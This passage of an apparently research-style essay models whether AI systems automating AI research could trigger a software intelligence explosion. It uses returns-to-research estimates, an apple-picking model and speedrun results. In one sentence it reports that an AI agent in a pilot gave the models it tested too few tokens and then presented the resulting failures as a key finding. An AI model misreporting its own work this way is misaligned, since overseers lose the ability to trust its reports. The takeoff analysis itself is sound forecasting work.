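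Copies of an AI researcher sometimes do better when they lose information. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, teams of agents stopped making much progress even when they communicated. Another 30 proposals per agent improved one such team's result by only 1.4%. On one programming problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions and started afresh finished 15% above agents working separately. Human researchers can't be reset this way, so this is an advantage of AI researchers, though it works by removing some of the shared context that was supposed to help them.

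### Why copies have similar ideas

Copies of one model have closely correlated biases, so a research direction that looks unpromising to one will probably look unpromising to all of them. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it.

The earlier bell-curve model, in which only the best idea counts, shows how much can be lost when copies have similar ideas. Suppose part of the variation in quality is common to all copies. If the correlation between any two copies' ideas is ρ, the expected advantage of the best idea over an average one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best idea from 1,000 copies is then about as good as the best from 55 independent researchers if the correlation is 0.5, or from four if it is 0.9.

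No one has measured this correlation for AI research, but several studies found that models' ideas are narrow. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without a reasoning stage produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas. Reasoning models produced a wider range, which suggests that the narrowness isn't permanent. However, no model proposed, without being prompted, that an effect might not exist.

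Agents also tend to settle on an idea too early. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models in November on tasks from its own work. None met the standard for employees on any task, and on research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents given the research questions behind two papers. The researchers who wrote those papers noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. The agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though their instructions set a minimum time for exploration.

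These tests covered what agents proposed but did not measure how much a thousandth copy adds to the first 999. Still, sticking with the first idea is worse in a large group of copies than in one researcher, because if every copy stops at its first attempt and the attempts are similar, a company pays for nearly the same attempt many times.

Copies also add less because their mistakes are correlated, which makes them less able to check each other. Maier reports that the agents in the 936-agent experiment shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models. They were good at comparing reported numbers with the output of code, but much worse at judging what the numbers meant. In the largest research area, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of human papers accepted at major conferences. This comparison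 favours the humans because their papers had already passed a selection process.

Similar copies of an AI researcher can do well without original ideas where known methods have not yet been fully applied. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a small pretrained model into a general assistant. They recombined known methods and soon converged on one recipe, yet their model scored 67.3 on the development tests, slightly above the 66.5 of the version released by the model's developer. Copies should do worse when progress requires an approach that none of them would choose.

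A company could diversify its AI researchers by training them on different material, letting them learn from different experience, or using several families of models. Trammell expects that such investment could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, but he considers the current similarity between AIs a severe limitation. For a near-term takeoff, I would give more weight to the similarity already found in experiments than to this possible future diversity.

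### Converting quality into numbers

The standard equation for idea production has no separate term for researcher quality, so Davidson's model, which underlies Forethought's forecast, converts an increase in quality into an equivalent increase in the number of copies.

His method starts from small differences between people. In his example, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same effect as tripling their number. He assumes that every further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again, so progress is ten times as fast after about 5.7 standard deviations. In the model, this is equivalent to having roughly 500 times as many researchers of the original quality (3^5.7).

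Five hundred ordinary researchers may be unable to do what one exceptional researcher does, and perhaps no number of them could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Davidson accepts that literal copies could not do this, and says the method doesn't need them to. The method assumes that quality is interchangeable with copies and that more copies always help by the same proportion. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes that the errors roughly cancel. The method converts a rise in quality into a huge number of imaginary copies, and the equation then gives those copies the large effect that the rise in quality would really have.

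This works if each step in quality remains as valuable as the last, which nobody can check beyond the human range. It also works only for the part of the growth that comes from quality. If a company runs 500 times as many actual copies, the same equation predicts the same tenfold gain, but Trammell's ceiling and the similarity between copies both apply in that case. Davidson thinks most of the progress in a software intelligence explosion would probably come from more intelligent researchers, so the objection weakens his forecast less than it would weaken one based mainly on the number of researchers.

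It is uncertain how much even modest improvements in the quality of AI researchers speed up progress. Davidson's median parameters imply that ten times the effective training compute produces AI researchers who make progress 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this from the AI 2027 survey and one of Greenblatt's estimates, he got only 2.2 times. After a hundredfold increase in effective compute, the two figures give speed-ups of 16 and 4.8 times. Davidson acknowledged that he may have given quality too much weight. But under the lower figure, doubling effective training compute raises the pace by 27%, while doubling the number of copies raises it by 52% if λ is 0.6. He finds it implausible that better models would help less than more copies.

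*TasteVal* (2026) offers some support for a large effect from better research taste. It compares AI systems with human experts on the part of research taste that concerns experiments. Better taste gets more progress from each unit of experiment compute, which extra copies of the same quality can't do by themselves. *TasteVal* estimates that this benefit doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while one set of parameters for the AI Futures Model assumes about 8 points. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, it would multiply the benefit by 9.6 under the first figure and 3.7 under the second. *TasteVal* calls its extrapolations naive, and they assume that the recent trend continues as models improve.

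Today's systems are well short of the world-class researchers at AutomatedCorp. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If two hundred thousand copies shared this weakness, they could waste a lot of experiment compute before one of them noticed.

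## How quickly AI improvements get harder to find

However many AI researchers a company runs, the easier improvements run out as they succeed. How much this slows progress depends on the difficulty exponent, β. In the equation for idea production, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose a company has just doubled its efficiency and wants the next doubling to take no longer than the last. The term A^(−β) has shrunk by a factor of 2^β, so R^λ has to grow by the same factor, which means research effort, R, has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Since r, the returns to research effort, is λ/β, this factor equals 2^(1/r). If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much, and if r is 2, about 1.4 times as much.

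### Estimating r from growth rates

Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating with respect to time gives:

proportional change in g_A per year = λ · g_R − β · g_A

In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side is zero. Then λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

For example, suppose research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8 months. Over two years, effort doubles twice and efficiency three times, so r is 3/2, or 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before.

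The formula is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. If the growth rate is falling, β · g_A is larger than λ · g_R, and the ratio of growth rates overstates r. If the growth rate is rising, the ratio understates r.

### Why growth data do not reveal β

The growth rates in the example determine the ratio λ/β, but many pairs of exponents have the same ratio:

| λ | β that fits the example | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Time for each doubling with a constant staff, compared with the one before |
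|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 times | 1.59 times |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1.15 times |

Choosing the square-root rule instead of a λ of 1 therefore halves the estimate of β. Extra researchers help less, but the difficulty of finding ideas also rises more slowly, because crowding explains more of the past need for extra staff. In the standard model, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r is above 1. Every row has an r of 1.5, so choosing the square-root rule does not change whether progress would accelerate.

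Taking λ and β from different sources can produce the wrong r. Combining the β of 0.67, which assumes a λ of 1, with a λ of 0.5 gives an r of 0.75, half the value that the growth rates imply. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, avoids this mistake. It takes an r of 1.25 from data on software, assumes a λ of 0.4 and sets β to 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. With a λ of 1, the same data would require a β of 0.8.

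Fluctuations in research effort could separate the exponents λ and β, but are usually too small to do so. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb: if the logarithms of efficiency and effort have a correlation of ρ, the useful sample for separating the exponents is the actual sample size multiplied by 1 − ρ². In data on the United States economy, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of observations are only about as useful as three.

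### Chips, farming and the whole economy

Those data come from Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper, which compared research effort with progress in several industries and in the United States as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady progress required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

But r can still be high where ideas get much harder to find. The research needed for each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold, as described earlier. If density doubled every two years for about 40 years, it doubled 20 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so r was nearly 5. Davidson found similar values for the price of computing power, about 7 over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. These estimates may be somewhat too high.

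The economy as a whole had much lower returns. Bloom and colleagues measured its efficiency by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year and research effort by 5.2%, a ratio of 0.27. With λ set to 1, their own method gave a β of 3.1, so r is 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the one before.

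Erdil and colleagues fitted a model with random fluctuations to the same data and got an r of 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The standard error is small only because they excluded results with a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. They also could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13), so the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity, and the estimate of r is reliable only if one already believes that it does.

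It is difficult to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find, partly because it is often unclear which research led to which improvements. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. AI has the same problem, since researchers in one branch often use ideas from another.

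### Evidence from software

Erdil and colleagues' best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted each improvement in its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into an equivalent increase in computing time, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes.

The estimate of r for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Testing and efficiency did not rise closely together, which also allowed separate estimates of the exponents, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. However, this λ describes the effect of running more tests, which are closer to experiment compute than to researchers. The estimate could also be biased if people ran more tests when they expected improvements.

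For Stockfish, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data. This method assumes steady growth, but the fitted exponents imply that efficiency growth was slowing by about 17% a year, so the assumption was badly wrong. Most estimates for AI rest on the same assumption because nobody has comparable data for language models.

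Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each of four other kinds of software. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 15 months | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
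| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |

The results in the last four rows depend heavily on prior assumptions because each field has only one observation. Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range for r, from 0.03 to 37, but treated steady growth as the typical case. Their estimate for computer vision is therefore almost the same as the ratio of growth rates, 1.45. With that same observation, λ could still be anywhere between 0.3 and 6, and β anywhere between 0.2 and 4.

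Only the range for logic solvers excludes 1, and its data are especially rough. The two-year doubling time is based on the usual rate of improvement in chips and a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI puts the most weight on the chess estimate. It also notes that the vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement-learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Neither measures the compute needed to run an AI researcher.

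### Estimates for AI research

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) defines r as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In steady growth, r matches λ/β because cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort.

They relied mainly on estimates by Erdil and colleagues, and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of about 4. They argued that r for AI should be higher than the efficiency data suggest, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements made after pretraining, and by another factor of two for new abilities. Their best guess was 1 to 4. Because the supply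 of chips available to researchers had also been growing, they reduced this to 0.5 to 2 for a takeoff with fixed hardware.

These ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. Davidson later listed his adjustments. He started from an r of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 for later stages of training. He then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer keep moving to larger training runs, and to 1.2 because returns may get worse before AI automates research. His range was 0.4 to 3.6. The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions, all of them guesses, nearly cancel. Without the doubling for capability, it would be well below 1.

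*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a narrower measure, which counts only improvements in how much research a given amount of inference compute can do. It divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86, and gets an r of 1.07 with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. (These are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, so 0.92 means growth by a factor of 2.5 a year and 0.86 by a factor of 2.4.)

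### Who counts as a researcher

The staff growth of 0.86 is for the leading AI companies only. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing the same efficiency growth by that rate would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. The narrower count leaves out the outside research that the leading companies use, while the wider count includes many people who contribute nothing to the best models. Erdil and colleagues point out that this choice matters most in new fields, where a narrowly defined group can start small and grow very fast.

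Headcount also doesn't measure changes in researcher quality. If efficiency and headcount both tripled each year but effective labour only doubled, as Greenblatt guessed, r would be 1 based on headcount and 1.6 based on effective labour.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a broader measure of research effort, which weights the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and inference compute by their shares of research spending. If a company divides its spending to get the most research, each share equals that input's elasticity. Without data on the shares, they assume that total effort triples every year, because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. Efficiency also triples every year in their calculation, so r is 1.

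That calculation leaves out the recent growth of AI labour. At OpenAI, the share of research compute going to coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months, equivalent to a continuous growth rate of about 9 a year. If such inference made up even 5% of research spending, it would raise the growth rate of effort from 1.1 to 1.5 and lower r to about 0.73, unless efficiency had also begun to grow faster.

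### How fast efficiency has really improved

Research effort is less uncertain than its results. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while learning the growth rate of research effort would remove 11%.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that efficiency grows roughly 3- to 4-fold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI measured the compute needed to train a model to a given level, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a guess, and a study of prices measured the falling cost of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

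Other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given level of ability, and includes improvements made after pretraining. The table shows the r that each rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

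| What the estimate covers | Growth of efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 0.08 |
| Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 0.43 |
| Pretraining to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process | 10 times | 2.1 |
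| Catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

MIRI's figures are probably too high for estimating r. A company that is catching up can learn from the published methods and outputs of stronger models, but the first company to reach a level of ability has no stronger models to learn from. AI researchers in a takeoff would be in the same position as that first company.

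The lowest figure, 1.09, is too pessimistic. It comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues that traced most past progress to methods whose benefits grow with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and about 77 times as much at 2017 compute levels. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that growth in compute may have driven much of what looks like algorithmic progress. But the 1.09 figure leaves out the transformer's advantage entirely, even though it was already large at the modest loss. Davidson's corrections for scale are milder. He based his cut in r from 3 to 1.7, about 44%, on image recognition data. In his separate example of two models trained a year apart, the correction reduced efficiency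 growth by only about a quarter, which seems more reasonable for comparing recent models.

Better training data raise a similar problem. In Patel and Han's comparison, better models account for only about a third of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, so excluding the gain from data would cut r by two thirds. That correction is too large if the better data came from research on filtering and generating text, which AI researchers could continue. It is more appropriate if companies paid people to produce the data, because a fixed number of researchers might not be able to replace that spending with ideas.

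Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would help settle how fast efficiency is growing. They also ask for measurements of efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of that growth depends on larger training runs.

### Giving compute some of the credit

Past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, so an estimate of r that counts only people attributes the chips' contribution to them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's figures, which *Efficiency vs Capability* also uses, show how large the correction could be. They put OpenAI's continuous growth rates at 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 a year for compute spending. If efficiency triples each year, a continuous rate of 1.1, and staff are the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.29.

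Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives a share of 59%, and a more detailed calculation gives about 75%. Weighting the inputs by a share of two thirds for compute gives:

growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

This lowers r to 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. In a software intelligence explosion, the correction is larger because labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. If labour has an exponent of one third, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%. The relevant returns are then a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

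Dividing by three in the same way lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates based on published papers from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. If labour's share were one half, as Forethought assumed in its later simulations, the estimates would fall only to 0.95 and 0.63. All these calculations also assume that the shares stay constant as labour becomes abundant. Whether they do depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

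Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments each year. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If the compute needed for useful experiments fell as fast as efficiency rose, researchers could keep running more of them on the same chips, and r would be 0.96 again instead of 0.32.

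Experiments may only be useful if they are close to the size of the largest training runs. If so, better algorithms would not reduce the compute they need, because companies use efficiency gains to train stronger models with the same compute. Growing compute would not have helped much in the past either, since the largest runs grew along with the stock of chips. If the number of such experiments stayed constant while efficiency tripled each year, the efficiency gains came from labour, and r is 1.29 even with fixed hardware.

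| Assumption about experiments | r if efficiency grows 3 times a year | r if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Their number grew with compute and would stop growing | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Better algorithms would make them cheaper as fast as efficiency rises | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Only the largest matter, and their number has been constant | 1.29 | 2.7 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for a takeoff. Even if the number of large experiments stayed constant in the past, each generation was larger than the last, so researchers could look for methods that work only at a scale nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, they would lose most of this source of new ideas.

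## Whether easy improvements keep returns high early in a takeoff

Improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, but a takeoff might begin with so many easy ones that this hardly matters at first. What counts as easy depends on who is looking, so an AI system with different strengths could still find many easy improvements in a field where people see few left.

Returns may be high early in a takeoff partly because the field is young. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses 10,000 person-years as a rough figure for all AI research so far. A hundred thousand AI researchers, each as good as a person, would match that in about five weeks, ignoring any losses from working in parallel. If the field had a million person-years behind it, matching the total would take them ten years. New methods also create room for further gains, because nobody has tuned them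 yet. And AI researchers might find improvements that people missed, since they can read every paper in the field and cost little enough to use on ideas that aren't worth an expert's time.

Sceptics answer that AI companies already pay very well for easy improvements, so people have probably made most of the ones that are easy for them. AI systems learned about research largely from what people wrote, and copies of one model tend to propose the same familiar ideas. AI systems might find a batch of overlooked improvements within weeks and then run out.

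### How quickly a fixed staff would slow down

The equation for idea production shows how long a burst of progress could last without any special stock of easy gains. Suppose a company's research effort jumps overnight and then stays constant. Let g be the growth rate of efficiency before the jump, and s the factor by which the jump raises it. As efficiency rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to A^(−β), which gives:

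A(t) = A(0) · (1 + β·g·s·t)^(1/β)

If efficiency had been tripling every year, g is 1.1. With a hundred times the researchers and λ at 0.5, s is 10.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Time until the growth rate has halved | 33 days | 66 days | 100 days |
| Rise in efficiency by then | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Rise in efficiency after a year | 12 times | 42 times | 102 times |
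| First year's gain, in years of progress on the old trend | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Time until growth is back to its old rate | 10 months | 20 months | 29 months |

On the old trend, which depended on continued growth in staff and chips, efficiency would have tripled over the year. The enlarged staff does much better, but a tenfold jump in pace produces seven to nine months' worth of progress in the first month and only about two to four years' worth in the first year. Diminishing returns therefore have little effect in the first few weeks but slow progress substantially over the first year.

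The growth rate halves once efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^(1/β), whatever the value of s. Adding researchers brings that point forward but doesn't increase the gains available before it. If a shortage of chips limited the initial jump to a factor of 4, the growth rate would take 83 days to halve at a β of 1 and 166 days at 0.5, and efficiency after a year would be 5 or 10 times its starting level. (All these figures leave out the extra AI researchers that a company could run as its algorithms improved.)

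Overlooked improvements would add to these totals, by an amount that depends on whether finding them makes further improvements harder to find. Suppose AI researchers quadruple efficiency at once by finding gains that people missed. If this makes further improvements harder to find, as any other rise in A would, efficiency after a year is 15 times its starting level instead of 12 at a β of 1, and 56 times instead of 42 at a β of 0.5. If the overlooked gains are separate from the rest and don't make them harder to find, the totals are 48 and 169. The usual equation assumes the first case, because it measures the state of knowledge by the single number A.

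### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, separate improvements that AI agents can find from those that only people can find. In their metaphor, people can reach every apple on a tree, but a robot can reach only those up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples remaining = h·e^(−k_P·x_P − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−k_P·x_P)

- h is the share of apples within the agents' reach.
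- x_P and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- k_P and k_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples per unit of spending.

(The original uses λ for the agents' reach.) Spending on people reduces both terms, while spending on agents reduces only the low apples in the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 20% of the apples, and that either a person or an agent would find 19% of all the apples on a certain budget. The table shows the results when the company spends that budget on each worker.

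| Workers | Share of apples found |
|---|---|
| One person | 19% |
| One agent | 19% |
| Two agents | 20% |
| Two people | 34% |
| One person and one agent | 34% |

A second agent finds almost no further improvements, because the first has already found nearly all the ones that either can find. But adding an agent to a person helps as much as adding a second person. Agents therefore look much more impressive when they start from code that only people have optimised than when they start from code that another agent has already optimised.

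A company with a fixed budget should use agents first, since they are cheaper, and switch to people when the next dollar brings equal progress from either. In the example, it switches after spending two fifths of an agent's budget, when agents have found about 14% of the apples. People then pick the same constant fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the agents have moved the company forward once without changing its rate of progress. Standard takeoff models instead assume that AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or replaces them, and either would raise the rate for as long as the AI is available.

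The next jump comes when a more capable model increases h. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI work on Paul Erdős's open problems in this way. AI had helped solve about fifty, some six hundred remained, and a few more might be solved after the next big advance in models.

The size of each jump is uncertain. From a loose reading of evidence up to March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents can improve a well-optimised algorithm by the equivalent of about a week of professional work. In another passage they put it at about a month. Either is tiny compared with 10,000 person-years, but the estimate is for one algorithm, and an AI company has many to optimise. Agents should do best on work such as improving prompts and the software around a model, where testing an idea takes little compute. They will probably find fewer easy improvements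 in pretraining, because learning whether a change works at scale can require a large training run.

### When the process could sustain itself

If the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them makes the next robot taller. In this version of the model, each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and the reach of the next generation rises by c for each additional apple. Let f(h) be the density of apples at height h. A small increase in reach then yields f(h) times as many apples, which raises the next generation's reach by c·f(h) times the original increase. Agents can keep improving without human help if:

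c·f(h) > 1

If c·f(h) is 1.5, an increase of 1 in reach leads to 1.5 in the next generation and 2.25 in the one after. If it is 0.75, the increases shrink from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56, and reach stops rising after a total gain of 4. In terms of METR's time horizons, the process sustains itself if doubling the agents' horizon improves their research enough to more than double the horizon of the next generation.

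This condition leaves out the apples that people have already picked above the agents' reach. If people have picked a share p of them, the model's equations imply that the condition becomes c·f(h)·(1 − p) > 1. If they have picked half, a value of 1.5 falls to 0.75, which no longer meets the condition. The argument that people have already taken the easy gains is therefore strongest for agents approaching human ability, because people have picked some of the apples just above those agents' reach. Above the height that people can reach, p is zero, though nobody knows how densely apples grow there.

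### Replies to the model

The model assumes a fixed set of possible improvements, but real discoveries create new things to improve. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery creates room for agents to make further improvements. Their example of a deep human idea is Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, which came out of a public contest in October 2024 and cut training time there by 21%. Agents that later worked on the same contest started from code that used Muon, and most of their successful changes refined how it updates parameters. If people kept producing ideas like this, agents would keep having easy improvements to make.

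The model leaves out that agents also make people faster. It also assumes that agents and people search at random. If people left the easy improvements to the agents and concentrated on the hard ones, together they would do better than the equation predicts.

How often the agents' reach increases also matters. If a much better model arrives every few months, a series of one-time jumps is hard to distinguish from a permanently faster trend. Results in mathematics suggest that reach can increase very quickly. The AI systems Tao described solved the easiest problems on a long list. By August 2026, AI had also helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set out in 1998 for the next century, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). But none of these replies makes a second copy of the same agent as valuable as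 the first, so anyone who bases a forecast on the number of copies still has to explain what the additional ones would find.

### Evidence from optimising small models

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, provides the most detailed public record of how improvements to training run out. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

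People still seem to find gains without much work. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. At that rate, halving the training time again would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. This is good evidence that improvements don't run out quickly in a young field, though METR calls the estimate very uncertain. The total 33-fold gain is weaker evidence, because many of the early gains came from applying techniques that researchers elsewhere already knew.

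Agents have contributed little of this progress. METR's study of discovery rates counts five improvements credited to AI. Cunningham and Shetty describe two that saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow code with library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip. But some contestants may have used AI without saying so, and progress has been steadier since September 2025, after eight months with little improvement.

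Direct tests of agents show larger gains. The company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in about 10,000 runs, according to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). By August, the best claim on that version was 2,600 steps, which the company describes as the human record.

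The company then tried 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. As Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports, the best run of each model closed the following share of the gap to 2,600:

| Model | Steps reached | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |

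Much of this fits the apple-picking model. More capable models got further, and almost every model found the same winning ideas, none of which was fundamentally new. Gains also slowed sharply within a run. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours and 284 in the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day.

But Fable 5 never quite ran out of improvements. When single changes stopped helping, it tested pairs of changes that each made training worse but helped in combination. Other strong models retried ideas they had rejected and found that some worked after the training recipe had changed. So the stock of easy improvements isn't fixed even for a single agent, because each successful change can make previously rejected ideas worth retesting.

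These results are better evidence about rediscovering improvements than about extending a record, because the agents knew that a better method existed and may have read about similar ones in training. The runs were also noisy, and two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day. Agents scored lower on harder tests. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect describes, agents working for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. When Owen and Bye asked agents to match a recent human invention, the agents achieved 15% of its benefit.

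Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project tested whether an agent could improve code that an expert had already tuned by hand. In March 2026 an agent worked for about two days on Karpathy's program for training a small model, and each attempt took about five minutes on one chip. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20 that Karpathy had not found, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. At the speedrun's rate of 16 hours for each 1%, these improvements would have taken a person about a month, although gains were probably easier to find here because fewer people had worked on the code. Cunningham and Shetty note that the changes were mostly adjustments to constants, and that some only changed the random seed.

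Agents have also found gains in systems that companies had strong reasons to optimise. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests programs, sped up a key piece of the code for training Gemini by 23%. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that code accounted for about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These savings are worth a lot of money, but when efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain takes only about three days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later helped raise the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%, equal to about six weeks of progress at the same rate. An AI company would need a steady supply of gains like these, in many parts of its software, to change the overall pace of progress.

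### Discovery rates in different fields

If AI systems could find many improvements that human researchers had missed, the rate of discovery should jump when companies put these systems to work. METR looked for such jumps around January 2026 and found very different patterns in software security, mathematics and optimisation.

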